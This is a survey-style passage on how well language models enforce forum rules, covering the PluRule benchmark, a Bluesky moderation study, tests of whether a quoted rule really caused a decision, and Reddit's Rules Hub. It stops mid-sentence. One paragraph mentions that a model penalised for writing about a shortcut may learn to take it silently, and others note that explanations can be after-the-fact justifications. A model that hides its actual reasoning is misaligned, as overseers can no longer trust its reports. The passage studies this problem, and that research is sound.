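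*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on real moderation decisions from 95 subreddits, using 500 removed comments and 500 that had stayed up from each. In the median subreddit, the model flagged 39.8 per cent of the removed comments (its recall), and 83 per cent of its flags were correct. Recall was 68 per cent in r/movies but only 11 per cent in r/askscience. Median recall was 63 per cent with the March 2023 release of the model and 40 per cent with the June release, on the same comments and with the same instructions.

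Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to list the rules each comment broke, but they scored only its decision to remove or keep the comment. Kolla and colleagues also scored only whether the model flagged a violation, so neither study measured how often the model named the right rule.

### How PluRule works

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how often a model picks the right rule. It contains 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits. For each comment, the model must choose one answer from a shuffled list of all the subreddit's rules and "No rules broken". Each violating comment is paired with a compliant comment from another branch of the same discussion, and the model judges the two separately. A model that always answered "No rules broken" would be right half the time.

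Like NormVio, PluRule takes its labels from moderators' public replies. The researchers collected about nine million replies from an archive of Reddit and compared the meaning of each one with the subreddit's rules. They accepted a match if the cosine similarity was above 0.79, and discarded the reply as ambiguous if more than one rule scored above 0.75. Most of the 672,493 matched replies then dropped out, usually because somebody had deleted part of the discussion. Finally, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct checked whether each remaining reply said that the comment broke the rule or only discussed the rule, and 82 per cent passed.

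To test the automatic labels, three of the researchers read 100 of the moderators' replies and chose the rule each reply cited. The labels matched their answers in 96 cases, and all four errors were among the 12 replies on which the researchers had split two to one. The labels therefore follow the moderators' words closely. The test did not measure whether the moderators cited the best rule, because the researchers judged the replies and not the comments the moderators were replying to.

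The dates of the rules are a more serious problem. The moderators wrote their replies between 2005 and 2023, but Reddit supplies only current rules, so the researchers used the lists from November 2025. Matching by meaning still works if a forum has reworded or renumbered a rule, but not if it has added or dropped one. Suppose the baking forum's moderators removed "That loaf is a disgrace" in 2019 under "Be civil", and the forum added "Be kind to beginners" in 2024. A model that chose the newer, more specific rule would be marked wrong. Nobody knows how many labels have this problem. ModQ's Lemmy data avoids it by using the rules in force when the moderator removed the comment.

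### GPT-5.2's score

Kachwala and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and several open Qwen3-VL models on 2,834 pairs of comments. In the table, "full context" means the earlier conversation, the original post and labels showing which user wrote what.

| Model | Violating comments: right rule chosen | Compliant comments: "No rules broken" chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No rules broken" | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
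| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct, full context | 32.4% | 72.4% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking, full context | 41.0% | 57.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning), comment only | 40.9% | 69.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning), full context | 43.3% | 72.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning), full context and images | 42.6% | 72.7% | 57.6% |

The two kinds of comment are equally common, so accuracy is the average of the two recalls. For GPT-5.2 with images, this is (42.6 + 72.7) / 2, or about 57.6 per cent. The run without images has the best score, 57.7 per cent.

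GPT-5.2 chose the cited rule more than two times in five. A model guessing at random would choose it about one time in eight or nine, since the subreddits in the benchmark have 7.5 rules on average. Kachwala and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as only slightly better than never flagging anything, which is true of its accuracy, but a model that never flags anything also never finds a violation.

The comparison also depends on how much a missed violation matters. If violating comments count double, GPT-5.2 scores (2 × 42.6 + 72.7) / 3, or 52.6 per cent. The trivial strategy's score falls further, from 50 to 33.3 per cent.

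The two Qwen models differ in the same way. The "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, finds the right rule for 41 per cent of violating comments, more than the "Instruct" version and almost as many as GPT-5.2. But its accuracy is lower than the Instruct version's because it flags far more harmless comments. For GPT-5.2, the researchers found no significant difference between low and high reasoning effort.

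Adding context raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by only 2.7 points, and the margin of error on each score is up to 1.3 points. The earlier conversation added 1.2 points, the original post 1.1 and the user labels 0.4, while images made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 had the subreddit's description and full rule list from the start, so a missing conversation doesn't explain most of its errors.

### Which rules are hardest

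Accuracy varied widely with the type of rule. The table gives GPT-5.2's scores with full context for some of the 27 types. The numbers of test pairs come from Mazzoni and Failla, who used all but five of those pairs.

| Type of rule | Test pairs | GPT-5.2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Civility | 467 | 69% |
| Self-promotion | 385 | 63% |
| Spoilers | 105 | 56% |
| Hate speech | 72 | 53% |
| Flair (tags on posts or users) | 140 | 46% |
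| Titles | 88 | 45% |
| Reposts | 83 | 44% |
| Low effort | 21 | 43% |
| Rules about location | 25 | 30% |

Each score includes the compliant comments, so a figure below 50 per cent means GPT-5.2 would have done better by never flagging anything. Some figures are very uncertain. The 43 per cent for low effort is based on 42 comments, and the true value could plausibly be between about 28 and 58 per cent. The evidence is firmer for flair, titles and reposts, which average 45 per cent across 311 pairs.

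Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models do better on rules that most communities share. Rules on civility and self-promotion fit this explanation, since they appear in far more subreddits than any other type. Across all rule types, however, the correlation between how widespread a rule is and how well a model enforces it was weak, and statistically significant for only one model.

Missing information may explain some of the other low scores. A model cannot recognise a repost without seeing the forum's earlier posts, and it cannot enforce a minimum karma score (the points users earn from other people's votes) without knowing the user's score. A better model would have the same problem unless the moderators gave it the forum's records.

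### When a comment breaks two rules

GPT-5.2 made one of its mistakes on a comment from r/santamonica, a forum about the Californian city. In December 2020, users were discussing a lawsuit over the redevelopment of a hotel, and one replied to another, "You must work for Dell." The comment also accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel and called him a "right wing a-hole".

PluRule's label for the comment is the forum's rule against calling people paid shills just because they disagree with you. GPT-5.2 chose "Respect other redditors" instead. In its reasoning, it called the "a-hole" remark a personal attack and did not mention the accusation about working for Dell.

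GPT-5.2's reasoning is weak, because the rule protects users of the forum and the insult is about Dell. Applying "Be civil" to the sourdough reply because it insults doctors is the same mistake. But GPT-5.2's answer is easier to defend, because accusing another user of being in someone's pay is arguably disrespectful, so the comment may break both rules. PluRule's scoring gives this answer no more credit than "No spam".

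The distinction matters more to the commenter, who might stop insulting Dell but go on accusing neighbours of working for him, than to a moderator who only has to decide whether to remove the comment.

PluRule records only one rule for each violation, so we can't use it to measure how often this happens. The researchers' filter for ambiguous replies also removed some cases in which a moderator cited two rules, but it did not remove comments like this one, where the moderator cited one rule and another might also apply.

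*MoMoE* (2025) prepared its training data differently, by instructing GPT-4o to list every rule that a removed comment broke. The instructions required at least one rule even if GPT-4o found no violation, so a removal with no basis in the written rules would still receive a label. These labels also reflect a model's judgment rather than a moderator's.

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models can find several violations in one text. Their benchmark has 980 harmful texts, 81 per cent of which have more than one label, and the model has to find every label. The labels are 12 general categories, such as insult, religion and drug abuse, rather than the rules of particular forums.

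Most models reliably recognised harmless texts, but even the best missed some violations in harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro F1 of 0.79 and a macro F1 of 0.54. Unlike macro F1, micro F1 pools all labels before calculating the score, so common categories dominate it. Insult appears 575 times in the benchmark and drug abuse only 34 times. The gap between the scores means that Gemini usually found the common violations but often missed the rare ones alongside them. In a forum, a system with this weakness would tend to cite the civility rule and miss a more specific one, as GPT-5.2 did in r/santamonica.

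GMP does not show how common such comments are in practice. Dong and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to merge short texts on related topics into longer ones so that several violations would occur together. Three language models then labelled the results, and people decided the cases where all three disagreed.

In a fairer version of PluRule, several moderators would mark every rule that a comment breaks, and any rule they agreed on would count as correct. GPT-5.2's score would probably rise, though nobody knows by how much. Some cases would still have no agreed answer, because moderators also disagree about whether to remove a comment at all. Alipour and colleagues tested language models on that decision alone. The best, Llama 70B, had a macro F1 of 0.61 where human moderators had not disagreed and about 0.51, which is close to guessing, where they had.

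### What a moderator would see

Suppose a forum runs GPT-5.2 on 1,000 comments, of which 50 break a rule. With the recalls from the run with images, the results would be:

| | 50 violating comments | 950 compliant comments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 21 with the right rule | 691 with "No rules broken" |
| Wrong answer | 29 missed or given the wrong rule | 259 wrongly flagged |

The moderator would have to read at least 280 flagged comments to find the 21 with the right rule, so only about 7 per cent of the rule labels would be correct. The published recall counts both missed violations and wrong labels as failures, so we cannot tell how many of the 29 errors would still reach the moderator with the wrong label.

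A model would probably flag compliant comments less often on an ordinary forum than it does on PluRule, because PluRule's compliant comments may be harder to judge than most. They come from discussions in which somebody broke a rule. The researchers also preferred comments that had low vote scores and shared as much of the conversation as possible with the violation. Some of the comments labeled compliant may be violations that no moderator noticed.

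The older tests used more ordinary comments. Kumar and colleagues' median figures imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 8 per cent of the 950 comments that had stayed up, or about 78. GPT-5.2 is a much newer model, so its higher rate of false flags on PluRule is probably due in large part to the choice of comments, although the instructions also differed.

In a queue where half of the 1,000 comments broke a rule, GPT-5.2 would label 213 correctly and wrongly flag about 137.

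### Past decisions and newer models

GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Mazzoni and Failla's October 2026 tests cover two newer systems, Jev v1.13 and Laya v0.3. Both choose from a list and return probabilities but write no text, so they can supply a rule label but not a free-text explanation.

Given only the comment and the written rules, Jev chose the right rule for 36.9 per cent of violating comments, and its accuracy was 52.0 per cent. Adding similar past decisions raised these figures to 43.9 and 56.4 per cent. Jev came close to GPT-5.2's best score without seeing the rest of the conversation. Laya chose the right rule for only 6.3 per cent of violating comments, even with past decisions.

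Past decisions helped much more in large forums. In PluRule's six largest communities, they raised Jev's recall on violating comments from 43.0 to 62.3 per cent, and its accuracy from 56.1 to 67.5 per cent. The smaller gain in the full test is unsurprising, because more than half of its subreddits have no past decisions in PluRule's training data. A busy forum that keeps good records could probably expect better results than the headline score, but a new forum could not.

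Mazzoni and Failla's results also show that accuracy can be misleading. Jev's highest score, 58.9 per cent, came from a version that could choose only "No rules broken" or a rule cited in the retrieved decisions. That score is higher than GPT-5.2's, but the version found the right rule for only 26.4 per cent of violating comments. Most of its correct answers were compliant comments that it labelled "No rules broken".

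The difficulty extends beyond Reddit. The same researchers tested Jev on sentences that broke one of 41 policies in Facebook's rules on hate speech. It chose the right policy for 27.6 per cent of them from the written policies alone, and for 54.3 per cent with similar past examples.

Showing a model the whole rule list may cause it to miss some violations. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 conversations between people and AI assistants, along with 57 rules for how an assistant should behave. The models judged each rule once on its own and once as part of the full list. Depending on the model, the verdicts differed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, and the models were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full list.

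In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin, a sleep aid, is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but flagged no violation when given all 57 rules.

A moderation system could therefore ask about one rule at a time, as CPL-NoViD does. This would probably catch more violations but also flag more harmless comments, and Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to measure that trade-off against. The effect may also be smaller on Reddit, because it grew with the number of rules and most subreddits have far fewer than 57. Requiring a verdict on every rule within a single answer made GPT-5.6 Luna more consistent but Claude Haiku 5.5 less consistent, so it is not a reliable solution.

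### Why ModQ scores higher

ModQ-Select, a far smaller model than GPT-5.2, has macro F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.89 on Reddit. The two models' tests measure different things, so these scores are consistent with GPT-5.2's poor result.

The largest difference is probably in the scoring. Unlike Kachwala and colleagues, Samory and colleagues gave credit for any rule from the right violation category. In r/santamonica, "Respect other redditors" and the rule on paid shills would probably both fall under incivility, so GPT-5.2's mistake would have counted as correct. Samory and colleagues' macro F1 is also generous for rare categories.

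ModQ was also trained on 80 per cent of the dataset its test comments came from, so its training data usually included earlier decisions from the same communities. GPT-5.2 was given only the rules and the context. Jev's improvement in the six largest communities suggests that such decisions help a lot, even without training on them.

ModQ also had easier choices, with an average of only three rules to choose from on Reddit and six on Lemmy. On Lemmy, the acceptable comments were also a random sample from the same communities, so many of them probably had nothing in common with a violation. ModQ's Reddit test did not have this last advantage because it used matched comments, much as PluRule does.

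Samory and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2, and Kachwala and colleagues did not test ModQ, so we cannot say which model would label a moderator's queue better. Someone could train ModQ on PluRule's 9,155 training pairs and count how often it chooses the exact rule.

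## Whether the quoted rule is the reason for the decision

A model can pick the same rule as the moderator and still have flagged the comment for some other reason. PluRule cannot detect this, because its score depends only on whether the two rules match. This matters more when a system quotes its policy, since a moderator who reads an exact quotation will probably assume the model applied that passage.

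In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected such quotations. They gave models a written policy for Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, and asked for a decision on each post. They waited until the model had decided before asking for an explanation and the passages of the policy that supported it.

### The Bluesky study

The researchers' benchmark has 4,000 posts, many of them with images, in four groups of 1,000:

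- random posts;
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled;
- posts that resemble the labelled ones but had no label;
- posts from verified organisations such as news outlets, which rarely break rules.

Two of the researchers judged every post and a third settled disagreements. None of the judgements came from professional moderators.

The full policy is about 3,000 words long, and the researchers divided it into 177 rules. It contains short definitions of labels such as "rude" and "threat", Bluesky's community guidelines, and detailed rules on what each label covers. Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions it gives its human moderators, so the researchers partly reconstructed the detailed rules. For the labels that Bluesky applies automatically, they had the language model Claude Sonnet draft rules from the documentation of Hive, the image-recognition service Bluesky uses.

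The table shows F1 for flagging, not for choosing the right rule.

| System | Random posts | Posts Bluesky had labelled | Similar posts without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's own service | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0 |

Bluesky's zero follows from the choice of posts, since that group contains only posts its service had not acted on. The scores on random posts are uncertain because only about 27 of them (2.7 per cent) broke the policy. Gemini's precision on these posts was 0.55, so 45 per cent of its flags were wrong.

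### What the models quoted

After each decision, the researchers asked the model, in the same conversation, to explain the decision in two or three sentences and to quote the policy exactly. They told it to use the policy's language and not to describe its reasoning process, so they were asking for a justification rather than an account of how the model had decided.

In their answers for the posts that Bluesky had labelled, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3 per cent of the 177 rules and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5 per cent. The two models cited similar rules when they chose the same label, with a correlation of 0.82 between their rankings of the rules, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation fell to 0.58 when they chose different labels.

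Majumdar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models which agree on a decision also judge the post in similar ways. A simpler explanation is that each label has its own definition, so two models that both answer "rude" will probably both quote the definition of "rude", whatever led them to that answer.

The quotations can also support opposite decisions. One post said, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and quoted the rules against promoting violence. Qwen3.5 labelled it safe and quoted a passage that allows vigorous debate and provocative political commentary. Both passages fit the post reasonably well.

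When the models disagreed, two of the researchers rated which model's quotations better supported its own decision. Their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the quotations were plausible.

The study doesn't report how many quotations matched the policy word for word. In one published example, Gemma 4's quotation leaves out several words from the definition of "rude", although the researchers may have shortened it for their table.

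### How a correct reason can be unfaithful

A language model generates each piece of text based on the text so far. When the request for an explanation arrives, that text already includes the policy, the post and the decision. To write a good answer, the model only has to find a passage in the policy that fits the post and the label. It could do this equally well for a decision made by another model or by a coin toss.

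Suppose a model flags the sourdough reply because it learned in training that telling people to ignore their doctors is dangerous. When asked for the reason, it quotes rule 3, on medical advice. This is the correct rule, quoted exactly, and a moderator would find it convincing. But the model would also have flagged the reply in a forum that had no such rule. If the baking forum later rewrote rule 3 to allow advice about allergies, the flags would continue.

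Another part of the Bluesky study suggests that models can often reach the same decisions without the rules they quote. The researchers removed the guidelines and detailed rules, and gave the models only the label definitions and examples of past decisions. For 82.4 per cent of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, Gemma 4 chose the same label as it had with the full policy. For these posts, a quotation from the guidelines may name a passage that the model did not need. This does not prove that the passage had no influence, however, because the examples may have taught the model the same distinctions.

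Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged, so the policy text affected their decisions overall. But this average effect cannot show which rule mattered for a particular post.

### Reasoning before the decision

A system can instead write out its reasoning before it decides. The reasoning can then influence the decision, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do.

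OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models of this kind, which anyone can download. A developer supplies a policy and the content, and the model reasons about the policy before it labels the content. The developer can read the full reasoning.

The accuracy figures come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the hardest test, the models received several policies at once and had to label the content correctly under every one. The larger model succeeded in 46.3 per cent of cases and the smaller in 43.6 per cent, compared with about 32 per cent for the general models OpenAI developed them from. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning takes too much time and computing power to use on everything a platform publishes.

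Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its decision either. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to interpret. The company avoided training the models to produce any particular kind of reasoning. Under such training, a model penalised for writing about a shortcut may learn to take it without mentioning it.

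### Four tests of a quoted rule

| Question | Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Is the quotation in the policy? | Search the policy for the exact words | The model did not invent the rule |
| Does the rule fit the comment? | Ask moderators who know the forum | The explanation is plausible, and the rule may be correct |
| Does the flag depend on the rule? | Delete the rule and run the model again | Without the rule, the model does not flag the comment |
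| Does the rule's wording matter? | Reverse the rule's meaning and run the model again | The model responds to what the rule says |

Searching for the quotation takes little computation, and a platform could do it automatically for every flag. ModQ-Extract passes this test because it selects its words from the rule list. Majumdar and colleagues' ratings are a version of the test of fit, although the raters were researchers, not Bluesky's moderators.

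Testing whether a quoted rule is the reason for a decision requires deleting or reversing the rule and seeing whether the decision changes. The Bluesky study did not do this with the rules its models quoted, and its closest test was adding whole parts of the policy. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 then kept the same decision to flag or not for 95 to 96 per cent of random posts, but nearly all of those posts were harmless under any version of the policy.

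### Deleting a rule when two rules overlap

In the baking forum, a beginner posts a photo of a flat loaf and somebody replies, "Only an idiot could ruin a loaf this badly." The reply breaks rule 1, "Be civil", and rule 4, "Be kind to beginners". Two hypothetical systems both flag it and quote "Do not mock anyone's bread" from rule 4. System A applies the forum's rules. System B flags the reply because it contains the word "idiot", then looks for a suitable rule.

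| Rules given to the system | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All four rules | Flags, quotes rule 4 | Flags, quotes rule 4 |
| Without rule 4 | Flags, quotes rule 1 | Flags, quotes rule 1 |
| Without rule 1 | Flags, quotes rule 4 | Flags, quotes rule 4 |
| Without rules 1 and 4 | Does not flag | Flags, quotes rule 2 |

If a tester deleted only rule 4, both systems would still flag the reply, and the tester might conclude that neither had used the rule. For System A this would be a mistake, because rule 1 is enough to justify the flag on its own. The systems differ only when the tester deletes both rules. System B then still flags the reply, but has to quote the rule on self-promotion, which doesn't fit. Even this test cannot show whether System A flagged the reply because of rule 1 or rule 4 when it had the full list.

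The same logic applies to reasons in general. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that each reason for calling a text toxic should be enough by itself, whereas a verdict of "not toxic" needs all its reasons to hold. They gave four models their own reasons and asked whether those reasons supported the verdict. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest, upheld its full set of reasons for more than 90 per cent of texts, but it often answered that a single reason was not enough. These models are now old, and the test measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they reflect how it reached its verdict.

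Real policies overlap in the same way. For the post about punching Nazis, Gemma 4 quoted both a guideline against inciting violence and the definition of "threat", so deleting either would leave the other in force. Exceptions work in the opposite direction, so if Qwen3.5 allowed the post because of the passage on vigorous debate, deleting that passage should make the model flag the post.

Deleting the quoted rule shortens the list, and Liao and colleagues found that models are usually stricter when they see fewer rules. A careful tester would therefore also delete an unrelated rule, such as the one on self-promotion, to see whether the shorter list alone changes the decision.

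Reversing a rule avoids some of these problems. When a tester deletes rule 3, the policy no longer covers medical advice, and the model may rely on its own views. If rule 3 instead reads "Medical advice is welcome", the policy explicitly allows the sourdough reply. A model that still flags the reply under rule 3 is not following the rule's wording. The tester should also reword the original rule without changing its meaning, which should leave the decision unchanged.

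### Tests that change the policy

Researchers have run tests of this kind on moderation models, but the tests below changed a policy without first asking the model which rule it relied on. They therefore measure how far the policy controls the model's decisions, not whether the rule it quotes is the reason for a particular decision.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models in *PolicyShiftGuard* on the same image under policies that allowed it and policies that banned it. Their Policy Shift Score gives credit only if a model answers correctly under both. A model that always reacts to a weapon in the same way therefore gets no credit, even though half its answers are right.

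GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a safety model designed to reason about its verdicts, had an F1 of 59.2 per cent on these images but a Policy Shift Score of only 3.2. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1, 57.8 per cent, and a Policy Shift Score of 45.5. The two models are nearly equal on F1, although GuardReasoner-VL-3B hardly responded to the change of policy.

Reasoning before answering raised the Policy Shift Score of one Qwen3.5 model from 18.6 to 29.8. But when Song and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter model, the version that reasoned first scored about 52, while the version that answered immediately scored 72.1.

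In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) ran a similar test on text with two small models. They first asked for decisions without any policy, then supplied a looser or stricter policy and counted how many decisions changed. Without a policy, Llama 3.1 8B allowed 68.6 per cent of a set of medical claims. A strict policy against contested and unverified claims changed only 10.2 per cent of those decisions.

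This figure overstates the model's resistance. The researchers counted every claim the model had allowed as a conflict with the stricter policy, but a claim that medical evidence supports should stay up under both policies. The results for the looser policies have the same problem, since some posts deserve removal under any of the policies. The step without a policy is still useful for judging explanations, because if a model removes a comment when it has no rules, the rule it later quotes was probably not necessary for the decision.

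Training can make models rely more on the policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a model on contradictory policies, so that the same text violated one policy and was acceptable under another. Some versions differed in only one definition, such as whether a hate speech policy protected a particular group. The model therefore could not succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

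CoPE had an F1 of 91 per cent for hate speech and 73 per cent for harassment on policies and texts it had not seen in training. The much larger GPT-4o had 87 and 30 per cent. The developers did not report how often CoPE correctly changed its answer when only the policy changed. CoPE also gives no reason for its decisions, so there is no quoted rule to test.

*Case as Judge* (2026) applies the idea to posts from RedNote, a Chinese social network. Its benchmark includes policy revisions that change the correct label for 20 per cent of the posts, while the posts stay the same.

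### What a final label hides: RuleSafe-VL

A model may also know which rule is relevant but misunderstand how it works with the others. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,166 image-text pairs. They split public policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules with 92 links between them. The policies cover nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injuries.

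The links describe how one rule affects another. A rule may have to apply before another becomes relevant, or it may change how strict another is, cancel it, or have no effect on it. For example, a policy might ban images of sexual violence but include an exception that cancels the ban when somebody shares them to condemn the violence.

The benchmark has four tasks. The scores are macro F1 in per cent, except in the last row, which gives the share of cases that a model got right in every context.

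| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply to the post? | 69.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91.2 |
| How do the rules affect each other? | 64.8 (Gemini 3.1) | 86.7 |
| Is there enough evidence to decide? | 64.5 (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 88.9 |
| Does the post break the policy in a given context? | 67.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91.5 |
| Is the answer right in every context for the same post? | 35.4 (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 84.2 |

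For 1,248 of the pairs, a moderator could not decide without knowing the audience or the purpose of the post. A photo of a wound might be acceptable in a medical lesson but not in a video for children. Models were poor at noticing when this information was missing. GPT-5.4 had a macro F1 of 51.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 had 38.6, while random guessing would give about 50. Showing the models the individual rules and their links changed the scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points, so access to the policy's structure was not enough for them to do the task well.

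The last two rows of the table show that a score for final labels can hide a model's inconsistency across contexts. Qwen3-VL-8B had a macro F1 of 63.1 when Lu and colleagues scored each context separately, but it was right in every context for only 35.4 per cent of posts. A model that always banned photos of wounds would be correct whenever the policy banned them, and its final label would not show that it had ignored the purpose.

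LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for safety, shows the same weakness. It had the highest score for recognising rules about visible or written content, 83.7 per cent, but scored zero on rules that cancel other rules. It could look accurate in a test with few exceptions and still remove news reports and medical advice that the policy allows.

RuleSafe-VL covers images with text in three high-risk areas, so its scores may not apply to forum comments. It also uses a separate prompt for each step. A model may name the right rule in one prompt but not use that rule to decide the outcome in another. A researcher could check this by deleting the named rule and any rules that overlap with it, then asking for the outcome again.

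## Reddit's Rules Hub and the rules moderators leave unwritten

To find out whether a language model relied on a rule, a tester has to change the rule and run the model again. But moderators can look up why AutoModerator, the pattern-matching program Reddit gives them, flagged a comment. *LLM-Mod* explains that moderators write AutoModerator's conditions as regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, and store them on a wiki page. When a comment matches a condition, AutoModerator takes the action the moderators chose for that condition.

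Suppose the baking forum's moderators write a condition that holds back any comment in which "safe" comes shortly before "coeliac". It catches the sourdough reply, but it misses "Sourdough is fine for coeliacs" and wrongly holds back the question "Is sourdough safe for coeliacs?" A moderator who reads the condition can see why it produced each result.

The matched condition is a faithful explanation because it triggered the action, but it doesn't show which rule the moderators meant to enforce. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes conditions that somebody may have written years ago before leaving the subreddit. Moderators can then still see what caused the flag, but not what the condition was for. Commenters usually can't read the conditions, and *LLM-Mod* criticises AutoModerator for not being transparent about its actions.

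Shagun Jhaver, a researcher who had moderated several subreddits, studied the program with 16 moderators. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), the program saved them time, but they still had to correct its mistakes.

### What moderators can do with Rules Hub

Rules Hub, which Reddit opened to more communities in August 2026, uses a large language model to judge whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a written rule, instead of checking it against a pattern. In the baking forum, it could in principle catch "Sourdough is fine for coeliacs" and leave the question alone.

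Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, quotes Reddit's description of the controls. Moderators can:

- choose which rules the system enforces;
- choose whether a suspected violation goes to the queue, to a filter or straight to removal;
- preview the results before they switch a rule on;
- read logs of what the system did.

On Reddit, a filter normally hides a comment until a moderator approves it, while a comment that software reports to the queue stays visible. A mistaken report takes up a moderator's time, but a mistaken automatic removal silences the commenter, and a moderator may never review it. Hutchinson warns that false positives may increase as moderators do less of the judging themselves.

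Reddit has introduced the tool in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who has access |
|---|---|
| Before August | Moderators from more than 700 communities, in a trial lasting a few months |
| August | New communities, starting with those created since 5 July |
| September | Communities that have no AutoModerator conditions, and moderators who signed up for early access |
| Later in the year | More communities, according to the August plan |

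Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, and the trial covered less than 1 per cent. It included members of the Mod Council Network, a group of moderators whom Reddit consults, who may be more willing than most to try new tools. The next communities to get Rules Hub were new, which also made them easy cases because they had few established practices for the software to get wrong. Reddit said in August that Rules Hub was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

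In the long term, Reddit plans for Rules Hub and two other tools to take over AutoModerator's enforcement work. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that AutoModerator's other functions will stay. Reddit has promised not to change how any community enforces its rules until it has shown with moderators that the replacements work. Reddit's October changelog does not mention Rules Hub.

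### What the logs and notices contain

According to Reddit's changelogs, reprinted in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), moderators can review the logs to understand why a rule triggered and then adjust the rule. This one-line description does not specify what a log entry contains. It could be the name of the rule, a highlighted span or a free-text explanation, each of which would help a moderator in a different way. A free-text explanation might be a justification that played no part in the decision, as in the Bluesky study.

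Moderators can preview a rule on sample content, including older posts, before they switch it on. The baking moderators could use the preview to check whether the wording of rule 3 controls the decision, by reversing the rule's meaning and running it on the sourdough reply. The changelogs report no test of this kind.

They also give no accuracy figures for Rules Hub. The September changelog mentions improvements to the model's performance but includes no numbers. In July, Reddit published figures for a different system, which enforces its site-wide rules on hate and violence. Enforcement actions had risen by more than 200 per cent, and false positives had fallen by more than 40 per cent. Without the starting values, we can't work out an error rate from these changes, and they don't measure accuracy on rules that volunteers wrote.

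The September improvements let Rules Hub cover some rules it could not support before. Reddit said some rules that had been off might now turn on, and that it would contact the affected communities first. An AutoModerator condition matches the same text until a moderator edits it, but a new version of the model behind Rules Hub could change decisions under the same rule, as a new release of GPT-3.5 did in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

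The August and September changelogs describe no notice telling commenters that Rules Hub acted or which rule it applied. Reddit has made other notices slightly more informative. Since September, people who visit certain removed posts from automated accounts may see that the post broke Reddit's Rule 8, instead of only "Removed by Reddit". In October, Reddit began testing a notice that tells authors when moderators have removed their posts by hand without adding a reason. The notice does not give a reason either, and the test excludes comments. In August, Reddit had listed "unclear removals" among the barriers new users face.

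### Two rules out of eight

Some moderators objected on r/modnews, the forum where Reddit announces changes to its moderation tools. In *Reddit mods*, Scott quotes one who called AutoModerator "load bearing" and said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said migration was still the goal.

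This is one moderator's count, probably from before the September update. Scott's newsletter doesn't name the subreddit or the six rules, so we can't tell what the rules had in common. But Reddit's September changelog confirms that the tool could not support some rules, and the complaint is consistent with PluRule, where general models had low accuracy on community-specific rules.

A model may be able to apply some rules, such as a ban on reposts, once Reddit supplies the missing records. A rule whose text leaves out what the moderators actually remove is harder to apply, because even a better model would have the same incomplete text.

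### Learning the criteria from past removals

*Decoding the Rule Book* describes how researchers tried to recover such criteria from moderators' decisions. They started with about 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed between May 2016 and March 2017. They added comments that had stayed up, so that each kind made up half of the data, and trained a separate model for each subreddit.

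An ordinary classifier processes a whole comment at once, so its verdict doesn't show how much any phrase contributed. The researchers used a design called PAT (Partial Attention Transformer), which cuts each training comment into two pieces. One piece is a random run of words, and the other is the rest of the comment with a placeholder in the gap. BERT processes each piece separately and gives it one score for removal and one for keeping. The model then adds the scores of the two pieces:

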